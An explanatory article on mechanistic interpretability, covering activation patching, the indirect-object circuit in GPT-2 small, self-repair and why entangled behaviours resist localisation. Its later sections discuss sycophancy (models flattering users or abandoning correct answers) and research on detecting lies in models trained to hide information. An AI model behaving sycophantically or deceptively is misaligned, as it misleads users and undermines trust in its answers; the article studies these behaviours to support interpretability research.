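# Mechanistic interpretability of complex, entangled behaviours in large language models

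## How researchers explain a simple behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that cause it. A large language model learns its billions of numerical weights from text, so its developers know how they trained it but not what procedure the trained model follows. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

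Researchers have had their clearest successes in explaining narrow behaviours, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Flattery, deception and long chains of reasoning have proved much harder to explain. Most of the tools researchers now use to study these harder behaviours came from work on the narrow ones.

### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token whose logit is one higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as probable.

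The model first converts each input token into a vector called an embedding, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. Each layer then adds to the residual stream twice.

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. It computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key sets the weight on that key's position, and researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with high weights. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the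 current position. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up.

The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which works on each position separately. It projects the residual stream onto a larger set of hidden units, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and projects back down. Each hidden unit is a neuron, and its activation is a single number. Below, "component" means an attention head or an MLP layer, the standard large parts of a transformer.

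Because components only ever add to the stream, its final state is a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out for a model with L layers as

final state = embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

The model gets the logit of a token w by taking the dot product of this final state with a vector for w, U_w. The logit therefore splits into a sum as well, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out:

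logit of w = embedding · U_w + Σ (attention_ℓ · U_w + MLP_ℓ · U_w)

Researchers can therefore calculate how much a given component added to the logit of "Mary", although a normalisation step before the output rescales everything and makes the split slightly less exact than the formula suggests. The formula also counts only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 may add nothing to the logit of "Mary" and still determine the answer, because it changes the input to a head in layer 9. Researchers have to intervene on the model to detect such indirect effects.

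### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents, often as a direction in activation space. "This text is in French" might be one. It seems rare for a neuron in a language model to stand for only one feature. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes interpretability much harder.

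The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting them overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic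 neurons can also arise without it.

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation that researchers claim produces a behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another. The basic test of such a claim is ablation, which removes a part's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. Zero is somewhat arbitrary, because later components may rely on a part's average output, so many researchers prefer the other two. To test whether a circuit is faithful, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how closely it still reproduces the full model's behaviour.

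### Activation patching, with invented numbers

Ablating a part shows that it matters for something. Activation patching can show what it matters for, because it replaces an activation with its value from a different, carefully chosen prompt. Take these two:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

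The right answer is "Mary" for the clean prompt and "John" for the corrupted one. The two prompts share their grammar, their setting and their pair of names, so a patch from one to the other leaves all of that alone and traces only the information about who is giving to whom. Suppose a researcher saves the output of one attention head on both prompts, then runs each prompt again with the head's output from the other. The invented results are:

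| Run | Logit of Mary | Logit of John | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 14 | 11 | +3 |
| Corrupted prompt | 11 | 14 | −3 |
| Corrupted prompt with the head's clean output (denoising) | 13 | 12 | +1 |
| Clean prompt with the head's corrupted output (noising) | 13.5 | 11.5 | +2 |

Denoising tests whether the head's output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. It moves the logit difference from −3 to +1, recovering four of the six logits that separate the two prompts, so the output is nearly sufficient. Noising, which tests whether the output is necessary, only lowers the difference from +3 to +2. The model loses one logit in six and largely keeps the behaviour without the head's output.

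These results are compatible, and one would expect them if another part of the model carried much the same information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare this to an OR gate, in which either input is enough, and point out that noising one input at a time would miss both. In an AND gate, where the behaviour needs both inputs, denoising one at a time misses them but noising finds them. Denoising a late component can also mislead, because its saved output already reflects clean versions of everything before it. A full recovery therefore doesn't show that the earlier parts played no role.

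The choice of measure matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because components add to logits directly, whereas the same two-logit increase can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can mislead, because a patch that only damaged the model would pull all logits together and move the difference from −3 towards 0, which looks like partial recovery. In the table, the logit of "Mary" itself rises from 11 to 13, so the patch is doing more than damaging the model.

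Even a clean result supports less than people tend to claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that parts are not necessarily the mechanism just because patching them changes the behaviour, since other pathways may do equally well. It endorses patching in both directions as a practical step towards closing the gap between these two claims.

### The indirect object identification circuit

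The best-known study of this kind is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It investigates how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like the clean prompt above. This task is called indirect object identification. A simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

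The team generated its sentences from 15 templates, each with the first two names in either order, and filled them with random single-token names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object (Mary) a higher probability than the subject (John) 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. That difference makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

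For comparison, each sentence had a partner with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The partner has the same grammar, but no name repeats, so no answer stands out. To ablate a head, the team replaced the head's output with its average over these three-name sentences from the same template. This removes the information that a name has occurred before while keeping the information that there is a name at that position.

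The team then worked backwards from the output using a refinement it called path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes, rather than for everything downstream as ordinary patching does. The researchers gave one head its value from the three-name sentence, froze all the other heads at their values from the original sentence, and recorded what would then reach a chosen receiver. They then ran the model again with only that receiver altered.

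With the logits as the receiver, three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out. They attended mainly to "Mary", and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, the team fed name tokens through the heads' value and output matrices. The same name appeared among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these three heads name movers. Two other heads lowered the logit of whatever name they attended to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

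If name movers copy whatever they attend to, something must steer them towards "Mary". Path patching into their queries turned up four heads in layers 7 and 8. Without the normal input from these four, the name movers attended more to the first "John", so the team named them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject. They pass on two pieces of information: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. By patching in outputs from sentences that reversed or scrambled one piece at a time, the researchers found that a simple sum predicted the logit difference well:

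logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here each signal counts as +1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and a scrambled name counts as 0. Position affected the difference more than twice as much as the name did. With both reversed, the difference fell to −3.16, and the model predicted "John" over "Mary" almost as strongly as it had predicted "Mary" over "John" before.

One more step back, at the second "John", the team found the heads that detect the repetition. Some attend directly to the first "John". Others attend to the token just after it, and they depend on still earlier heads that copy each token's identity one position forward. The full inventory comes to 26 heads:

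| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about a token to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
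| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names mainly when the name movers are missing |

The backups surprised the team. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. This was an early example of self-repair, the tendency of later components to compensate for an ablated one.

Induction heads were the only class that was already well known. Given a sequence in which A was followed by B, an induction head responds to the next A by raising the score of B. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks B as the token that came after A. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that such heads drive most of a model's ability to predict better as its context grows. Their evidence was causal in small models and mainly correlational in large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure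 in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported that ablating the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic sequence task, while ablating the same number of random heads had little effect. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a rival candidate for driving in-context learning, "function vector" heads. In the name task, the induction heads served a different purpose, supplying a position to the S-inhibition heads.

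Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they ablated everything outside the circuit and compared its logit difference with the full model's. The circuit fell short by 0.46 out of 3.56, hence the often-repeated figure of 87%. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets that opened a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the whole effect. To test minimality, they checked whether each head in the circuit still mattered after they removed a chosen set of other heads, and each one changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

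The faithfulness figure deserves less weight than it usually gets. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the full circuit did, but simple knockouts easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. Later work found that many different circuits can account for the same task. The analysis also covered only attention heads. The model failed the task when the team knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, and nobody had explained what those layers contribute.

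Still, the explanation did predict a way to make the model fail. If the model picks out "John" because "John" repeats, then repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. When the team inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The team concedes that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

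### Why it worked, and where the conditions fail

Four things made this study possible. The answer is one token, so a single number, the logit difference, measures success and can be split into contributions from the model's components. A matched counterfactual prompt removes the crucial information and little else. The templates keep the roles aligned, so "the head's output at the second John" means the same thing in every sentence and results can be averaged meaningfully. The model has only 144 heads, so a team can patch every one and then examine the interesting ones by hand. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the same task years later, citing its easily scored answer and controlled template.

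An entangled behaviour has causes spread across many interacting components that also serve other behaviours, and it tends to fail all four conditions. One example is sycophancy, a chat model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The model may overpraise a weak poem, or withdraw a correct answer when the user doubts it. No single token shows sycophancy, so someone has to judge whole replies. Deleting the user's opinion from the prompt gives an imperfect counterfactual, because it also changes the tone, the length and what the model can infer about the user. Sycophancy appears as readily in code review and medical questions as in poetry, and these prompts share no template. It matters most in chat models far larger than GPT-2 small.

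Current methods are poorly suited to complex behaviours such as sycophancy. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit-discovery techniques explain the production of one specific token, and that behaviours which unfold over many tokens remain hard to isolate. Sycophancy also very likely shares machinery with other behaviours, such as tracking what a user believes, following instructions and staying polite. If ablating part of that machinery reduced flattery, researchers would still have to find out whether the model had become more honest or had just stopped tracking what the user believes.

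## Why spread-out behaviours resist localisation

Localising a behaviour means finding a small part of the model that accounts for it. Researchers usually change one part at a time and keep the parts whose removal weakens the behaviour. This method works when each important part has a visible effect of its own, but it often fails on entangled behaviours, for at least seven reasons. Most of the evidence for these reasons comes from small models and narrow tasks, where researchers know enough about the right answer to notice when an experiment goes wrong. It is largely an inference, though a fairly safe one, that the same problems affect sycophancy or deception.

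### Redundant paths and jointly necessary paths

Suppose two paths through a model, A and B, both carry the information that decides its answer. Score the behaviour 1 if the model answers as it does on the clean prompt, and 0 if it answers as it does on the corrupted one. The results of patching depend on whether the model needs one path or both:

| Intervention | Either path is enough | The model needs both |
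|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, no change | 1 | 1 |
| Clean prompt, noise A or B alone | 1 | 0 |
| Clean prompt, noise both | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, no change | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, denoise A or B alone | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, denoise both | 1 | 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe redundant paths as OR gates and jointly necessary paths as AND gates. A researcher who noises only one part at a time may conclude that neither of two redundant paths matters, or that each of two jointly necessary paths is the whole cause. Redundancy is also one reason different searches can return different circuits for the same task.

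Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, put the two gates in a more general form. They proved that noising a part measures its denoising effect plus an interaction term:

interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted

Each term is the model's score in that run. For the redundant paths the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for the jointly necessary ones it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The attention head in the previous section had invented scores of +3, +1, +2 and −3, so its interaction is −3. This is the one logit lost by noising the head minus the four logits recovered by denoising it.

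In GPT-2 small's name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a negative interaction for a name mover, which has backups, and a positive one for an S-inhibition head, which works through the name movers. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) covers all 45 pairs among ten heads from the same task and reports a similar pattern. Heads with the same role, such as two name movers, were mostly redundant. An induction head and an S-inhibition head depended most on working together.

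### Self-repair

In the example above, path B does the same thing whether or not A is there. In self-repair, by contrast, a later component changes its output when an earlier one is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

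The team measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was its direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The second was how far that logit fell when the team ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. On most prompts and in most layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also removes information that later layers use.

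To find out why, the researchers ablated one attention layer at a time and recalculated the direct effects of all the later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP layers, which often push down the leading token, pushed it down less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, the method of randomly disabling units during training that Wang and colleagues had suspected of producing their backup heads.

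Because removing a whole layer is crude and factual prompts are a narrow set, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

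Many late-layer heads in several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot. For the same head, it might restore little on one token and overshoot on another, so that the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clean explanation was unlikely and identified two contributing causes.

One is normalisation. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size. A head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes it larger, so ablating the head shrinks the stream, and the division then scales up everything that is left. With S for the size before ablation and S′ for the size after it:

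change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In a hypothetical example, the original logit is 15, a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to zero, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate normalisation's share at perhaps 30%.

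The other cause is "anti-erasure". Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the difference of 0.7 looks like repair. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

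Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that something like anti-erasure is the general explanation. They think the later parts oppose the earlier one all along, and ablation merely releases this opposition. They tested this on true and false statements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They moved these core neurons in steps from their normal values to their values on the opposite statement, and measured what 81 later neurons and other directions contributed at each step.

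The team found that the directions' contributions changed roughly linearly as the core signal weakened. A backup that switches on in an emergency should instead contribute a constant amount up to some point and then contribute more. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and 52 of those contributed more to the right verdict as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses the team checked.

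This is good evidence against emergency switches on that task, but weaker evidence for a general law, because the team selected directions that write words for truth and falsity and its task is a single clean contrast. Rushing and Nanda found disorder in ordinary text. This difference may also explain why the two estimates for normalisation differ so much.

Parts of a model can oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (unrelated vectors would score about 0). In the OLMo models, whose training checkpoints are public, this pattern was absent early in pretraining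 and grew stronger as training continued. But GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, didn't show the pattern, so it can't fully explain why backup heads exist.

All this makes "importance" ambiguous. The head in the anti-erasure example contributes 1 logit, but removing it would lower the total by only 0.3. Ranking heads by contribution can therefore put a different head first than ranking them by the effect of removal.

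### Searching for backup circuits

Self-repair also hides the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) revisited the name task in GPT-2 small. In its version, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight known backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

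To find backups, they ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and rank heads by how much their effect grows. They scored the ranking by the chance that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing would give 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard method that uses only the intact model. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so these heads back up the name movers in particular. Holding normalisation fixed raised the score to 0.983, which suggests that normalisation did not create these backups.

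The method needs a researcher to specify the primary parts, which are usually unknown for an entangled behaviour. It also worked less well outside the setting it was developed in. On twelve held-out tests covering four kinds of head, the average correlation between its ranking and directly measured repair was only 0.12.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for backups and found none. They studied animacy, the distinction between things that are alive or can act on purpose and everything else. A model should predict a word for a person after "The bridge was designed by the" and a word for a thing or event after "The bridge was destroyed by the". This behaviour is much simpler than sycophancy, but it has no single right answer, so they scored it as the average logit of 400 to 450 words for people minus the average logit of a similar number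 of words for inanimate things.

They tested GPT-2 small and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,532 pairs of prompts. Each model passed on 45% to 50% of the pairs, where chance is 25%, and they studied only the pairs each model got right. They ranked the connections between components by an approximate measure of their effect, then looked for the smallest top-ranked set that recovered 85% of the difference between the paired prompts. This set contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other models, which is large compared with the circuits researchers have reported for tasks such as the name task.

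These large circuits contained a small core. Ablating the 20 top-ranked connections left less than 10% of the effect in every model. In Qwen it left 1.5%, while ablating any other set of 20 that the team tried left at least 58%.

To test for a backup, Punzo and colleagues deleted the whole circuit from the graph of connections and ran the same search on the rest. The best circuit they found recovered less than 0.05% of the effect in every model. They also found no strong backup when they deleted only the core 20 connections. They caution that a search using a different score, different data or a much larger and more diffuse set of connections might still find one.

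Deleting a whole circuit can also hide backup components. Backup name movers depend on the same early steps as the name movers they replace, and deleting the whole circuit removes those steps too. The animacy circuits begin with a heavily used connection from the input to the first MLP layer, so deleting them could have cut off the input to a backup for a late step and made it look absent. The test is therefore decent evidence against a second, separate route through the model, but weaker evidence against backups along the same route.

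The circuits also captured only part of the behaviour. They mostly kept working when the team changed either the sentences or the type of answer. When both changed, the circuits' accuracy fell to between 5% and 52%, while the full models still scored at least 84%. So other parts of the models must handle some of what is called "animacy".

### Effects that do not add

Testing components together would expose redundancy, but there are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so testing each component alone takes only 156 experiments. Testing every pair takes 12,090, and testing every group of three takes 620,620. Individual tests can't replace group tests, because a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more. Disabling redundant components together does more damage than the sum of their individual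 effects, while disabling jointly necessary components together does less.

When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 heads on the name task, the logit difference fell by 3.68. It fell by more when they ablated only the 26 heads of the published circuit, so the other 118 heads, still running without the circuit, must have pushed the model further towards the wrong name.

There is some direct evidence from sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) distinguishes three forms of it and reports the effect of ablating ten influential heads at once. For one form, the joint effect was 0.96 times the sum of the single effects, so the sum was a good estimate. For the other two it was 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum, so studying only the first form would have overstated how well single effects predict joint ones.

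Interactions also tend to grow as the two prompts become less alike. When the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it dropped to 0.15. Counterfactuals for sycophancy differ in far more than a name, so noising and denoising will probably disagree there as well.

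Benchmarks can hide the problem. Researchers often test their methods on small transformers built from known programs, because they then know the right circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers and found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of them, so a method can do well on such models and still fail on a trained one.

### Many small contributions

Some behaviours may have no large parts to find. Suppose 100 components each add 0.03 to a logit difference of 3, and the standard error of each measured effect is 0.05 with 200 prompts. Each real effect is then smaller than its standard error. For an effect of 0.03 to reach three standard errors, the standard error would have to fall to 0.01, which takes 25 times as many prompts. Lowering the threshold to two standard errors doesn't help much, because about seven of the 156 components in GPT-2 small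 would pass it by chance even if none of them mattered. Averaging over prompts that the model solves by different mechanisms dilutes each contribution further.

Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about the effect of self-repair on circuit searches, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, and even a large underestimate of their importance won't change which parts stand out. But they say that uneven self-repair may lead researchers to wrongly include or exclude borderline parts. In a behaviour made of small contributions, nearly every part is borderline. The animacy results fall in between, with a few indispensable connections and many weaker ones that the model needs for the full effect.

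### Parts that also do other jobs

The induction heads that pass on a position in the name task also continue the sequence on repeated text, so ablating one removes both functions. By one estimate, at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that neurons, heads and layers are not natural units for taking a model apart, and note that some representations may span several layers. Researchers still disagree about how much of this is due to superposition.

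General damage to a model can be mistaken for a specific finding. A model that can no longer follow the conversation, for example, will also flatter less. Gong and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much each ablation changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. Removing the name movers and their known backups gave a divergence of 0.09, where zero means no change. Removing the name movers and eight random heads instead gave 0.24, and removing the name movers and the eight heads ranked just below the team's top eight gave 0.86. All of these ablations affect the name task to some degree, and only the check on unrelated text shows how unspecific some of them are.

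The attention heads involved in different forms of sycophancy seem to overlap heavily. *Gotta Catch them all* counts a head as selective for one of three forms if ablating it disrupts that form at least 1.5 times as much as the others. Of the 96 heads examined, 26 were selective for the same form, and none were selective for either of the other two. The two most influential heads in one layer contributed to all three forms.

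### Nonlinearity and misleading gradients

A large model has too many connections to patch one at a time, so researchers often use gradients to estimate each patch's effect. The gradient is the rate at which the result changes for a very small change in a part's output. Multiplying it by the difference between the part's clean and corrupted outputs estimates the effect of the patch. A few runs of the model are enough to estimate the effects for every connection.

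A gradient-based estimate of patching's effect is exact only if the gradient stays constant between the clean and corrupted inputs, and in a nonlinear layer it doesn't. For example, a unit's output might equal its input up to 1 and stay at 1 after that. If the clean input is 3 and the corrupted input is 0, patching changes the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Normalisation causes a related error because it divides each contribution by a quantity that depends on all the others. Removing a large contribution changes that quantity, so a gradient measured in the intact model becomes slightly wrong.

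Punzo and colleagues used a common remedy, averaging the gradient over steps between the corrupted and clean values. In the example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is one third. Multiplying that by the difference of 3 gives the right answer, 1. But averaging doesn't reveal dormant backups. When Gong and colleagues applied the same technique to the intact GPT-2 small, it scored 0.581 at finding the known backup heads, not far above guessing. They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score built from those three measurements can tell them apart.

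### Causes at many token positions

Only components at the final position can affect the next token directly. McGrath and colleagues point out that anything the model computes at an earlier position has to pass through at least one attention head to reach the output. The relevant information may sit at many of those earlier positions. A user who writes "I spent three years on this poem and I think it's my best" signals a hope for praise in several places, and the model may also copy a summary of it to the full stop. This is another form of redundancy, because patching one position leaves the information at the others intact.

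Testing each token position separately also multiplies the number of experiments. With a 15-token prompt, GPT-2 small's 156 components become 2,340 places to intervene and about 2.7 million pairs. Free text has no template to keep the positions aligned, so "the third word of the user's opinion" has no fixed counterpart in the next prompt. Long replies make alignment harder because each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so once a patch changes an early word, the patched and unpatched runs are continuing different texts.

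### Symptoms in an experiment

Several of these causes can produce the same null result, so a researcher usually needs a second measurement to tell which one did.

| Cause | Typical symptom |
|---|---|
| Redundant paths | Noising either part alone does nothing; noising both destroys the behaviour |
| Jointly necessary paths | Denoising either part alone does nothing; noising either one destroys the behaviour |
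| Self-repair | The logit falls by less than the part's direct effect, and later parts change their contributions |
| Interaction | The effect of a group differs from the sum of its members' effects; noising and denoising rank parts differently |
| Many small contributions | No part stands out from the noise, yet removing a large group does far more damage than removing a random group of the same size |
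| Parts shared with other behaviours | The behaviour weakens, and predictions on unrelated text change too |
| Nonlinear layers and normalisation | The gradient estimate is near zero, but actually patching the part has a clear effect |
| Many token positions | Patching any one position does little; patching the whole passage does a lot |

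## Specifying the behaviour before tracing it

Patching needs a measurable output and a contrasting prompt, and a broad label such as "sycophancy" supplies neither. Automating the search doesn't remove this requirement. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for automated circuit discovery, notes that researchers must express the behaviour as a pair of prompts whose logit difference isolates the parts responsible. If they choose the pair badly, they may get a clear explanation of a behaviour they didn't intend to study.

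### From a label to a definition

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, split sycophancy into agreement and praise. Suppose a user writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5. What do you think 18 − 12 is?" If the model answers 5, they count this as sycophantic agreement. If the user claims 6 and the model answers 6, they count it as genuine agreement. They count praise such as "You are brilliant" separately, whether or not the user's claim is right.

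A model that can't subtract might also answer 5, so the team kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. On those questions, the main model studied almost never agreed with a false claim, so the team had to induce sycophantic agreement by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations. They could raise or lower each of the three behaviours with little effect on the other two, including in free-form conversations over several turns. This is good evidence that the behaviours can be separated inside a model, but weaker evidence about what makes a model flatter someone unprompted.

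Deception is harder to define because the definition refers to beliefs. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. If developers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe this or may learn the sentence as a reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and for most of these models found limited evidence that the model held the beliefs it was supposedly lying about. A researcher who traced the "deception" in such a model might accurately explain a reflex instead of a lie.

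Checking the model's answer under a neutral prompt doesn't fully solve this, because a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think Gemini wasn't lying, because the prompt had probably changed its belief about its identity. To tell strategy from reflex, they suggest varying the scenario and checking whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes. For example, a dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may have learned only that whining works. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that is some evidence of reflex.

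### Choosing what to measure

In the subtraction example, the obvious measure is the logit of 5 minus the logit of 6, which is positive when the model leans towards repeating the claim. Each of the common alternatives can hide something:

| Measure | What it tracks | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Preference between two chosen answers | Changes that affect both answers equally, or that favour a third |
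| Log-probability of one answer | How likely that answer is against all others | Growing confidence once the answer is nearly certain |
| Probability of one answer | The same, on a scale that exaggerates changes near a threshold | Parts that push down an answer that is already unlikely |
| Accuracy | Whether the top answer is right | Contributions too small to change the top answer |
| KL divergence | Change in the whole next-token distribution | Which of the changes matter for the behaviour |
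| Graded response | The quality of a whole reply, as a person or another model scores it | Where in the reply the behaviour began, and the grader's own mistakes |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's normal probabilities P with its probabilities Q after an intervention. It sums P(w) × log(P(w)/Q(w)) over every token w and is zero only when the two distributions match.

The choice of metric can decide which parts a researcher finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the search for important heads in GPT-2 small's name task, flagging any head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With logit difference, they found both of the heads that lower the right name's score. With probability, they missed one. The right name's probability on the corrupted prompts was already only 0.03,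 so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by 0.027 to be flagged, and the missed head lowered it by 0.022. When they used three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts instead, the probability started at 0.0005 and neither head was flagged.

Accuracy is an especially risky measure for entangled behaviours. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when many parts of a model each contribute a little, accuracy may attribute the whole effect to whichever part happens to push the model over the threshold. They recommend using several measures, which adds little computation to running the model, and looking closely wherever they give conflicting results.

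Measuring sycophancy in ordinary replies usually requires grading each reply, and the grade doesn't split into contributions from the model's components. A researcher can work around this by using the grades to establish that the behaviour is there, then tracing the logits at an early token where flattering and honest replies diverge. But this explains only the divergence at that token, and the reply may contain several more such points.

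### Choosing the contrasting prompt

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how the choice of second prompt determines what patching traces. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces how the model handles the landmark. Translating the prompt into Italian traces how it handles the language, and comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" traces which fact about the landmark it retrieves. Patching won't reveal a component that does the same thing on both prompts, even if that component is essential.

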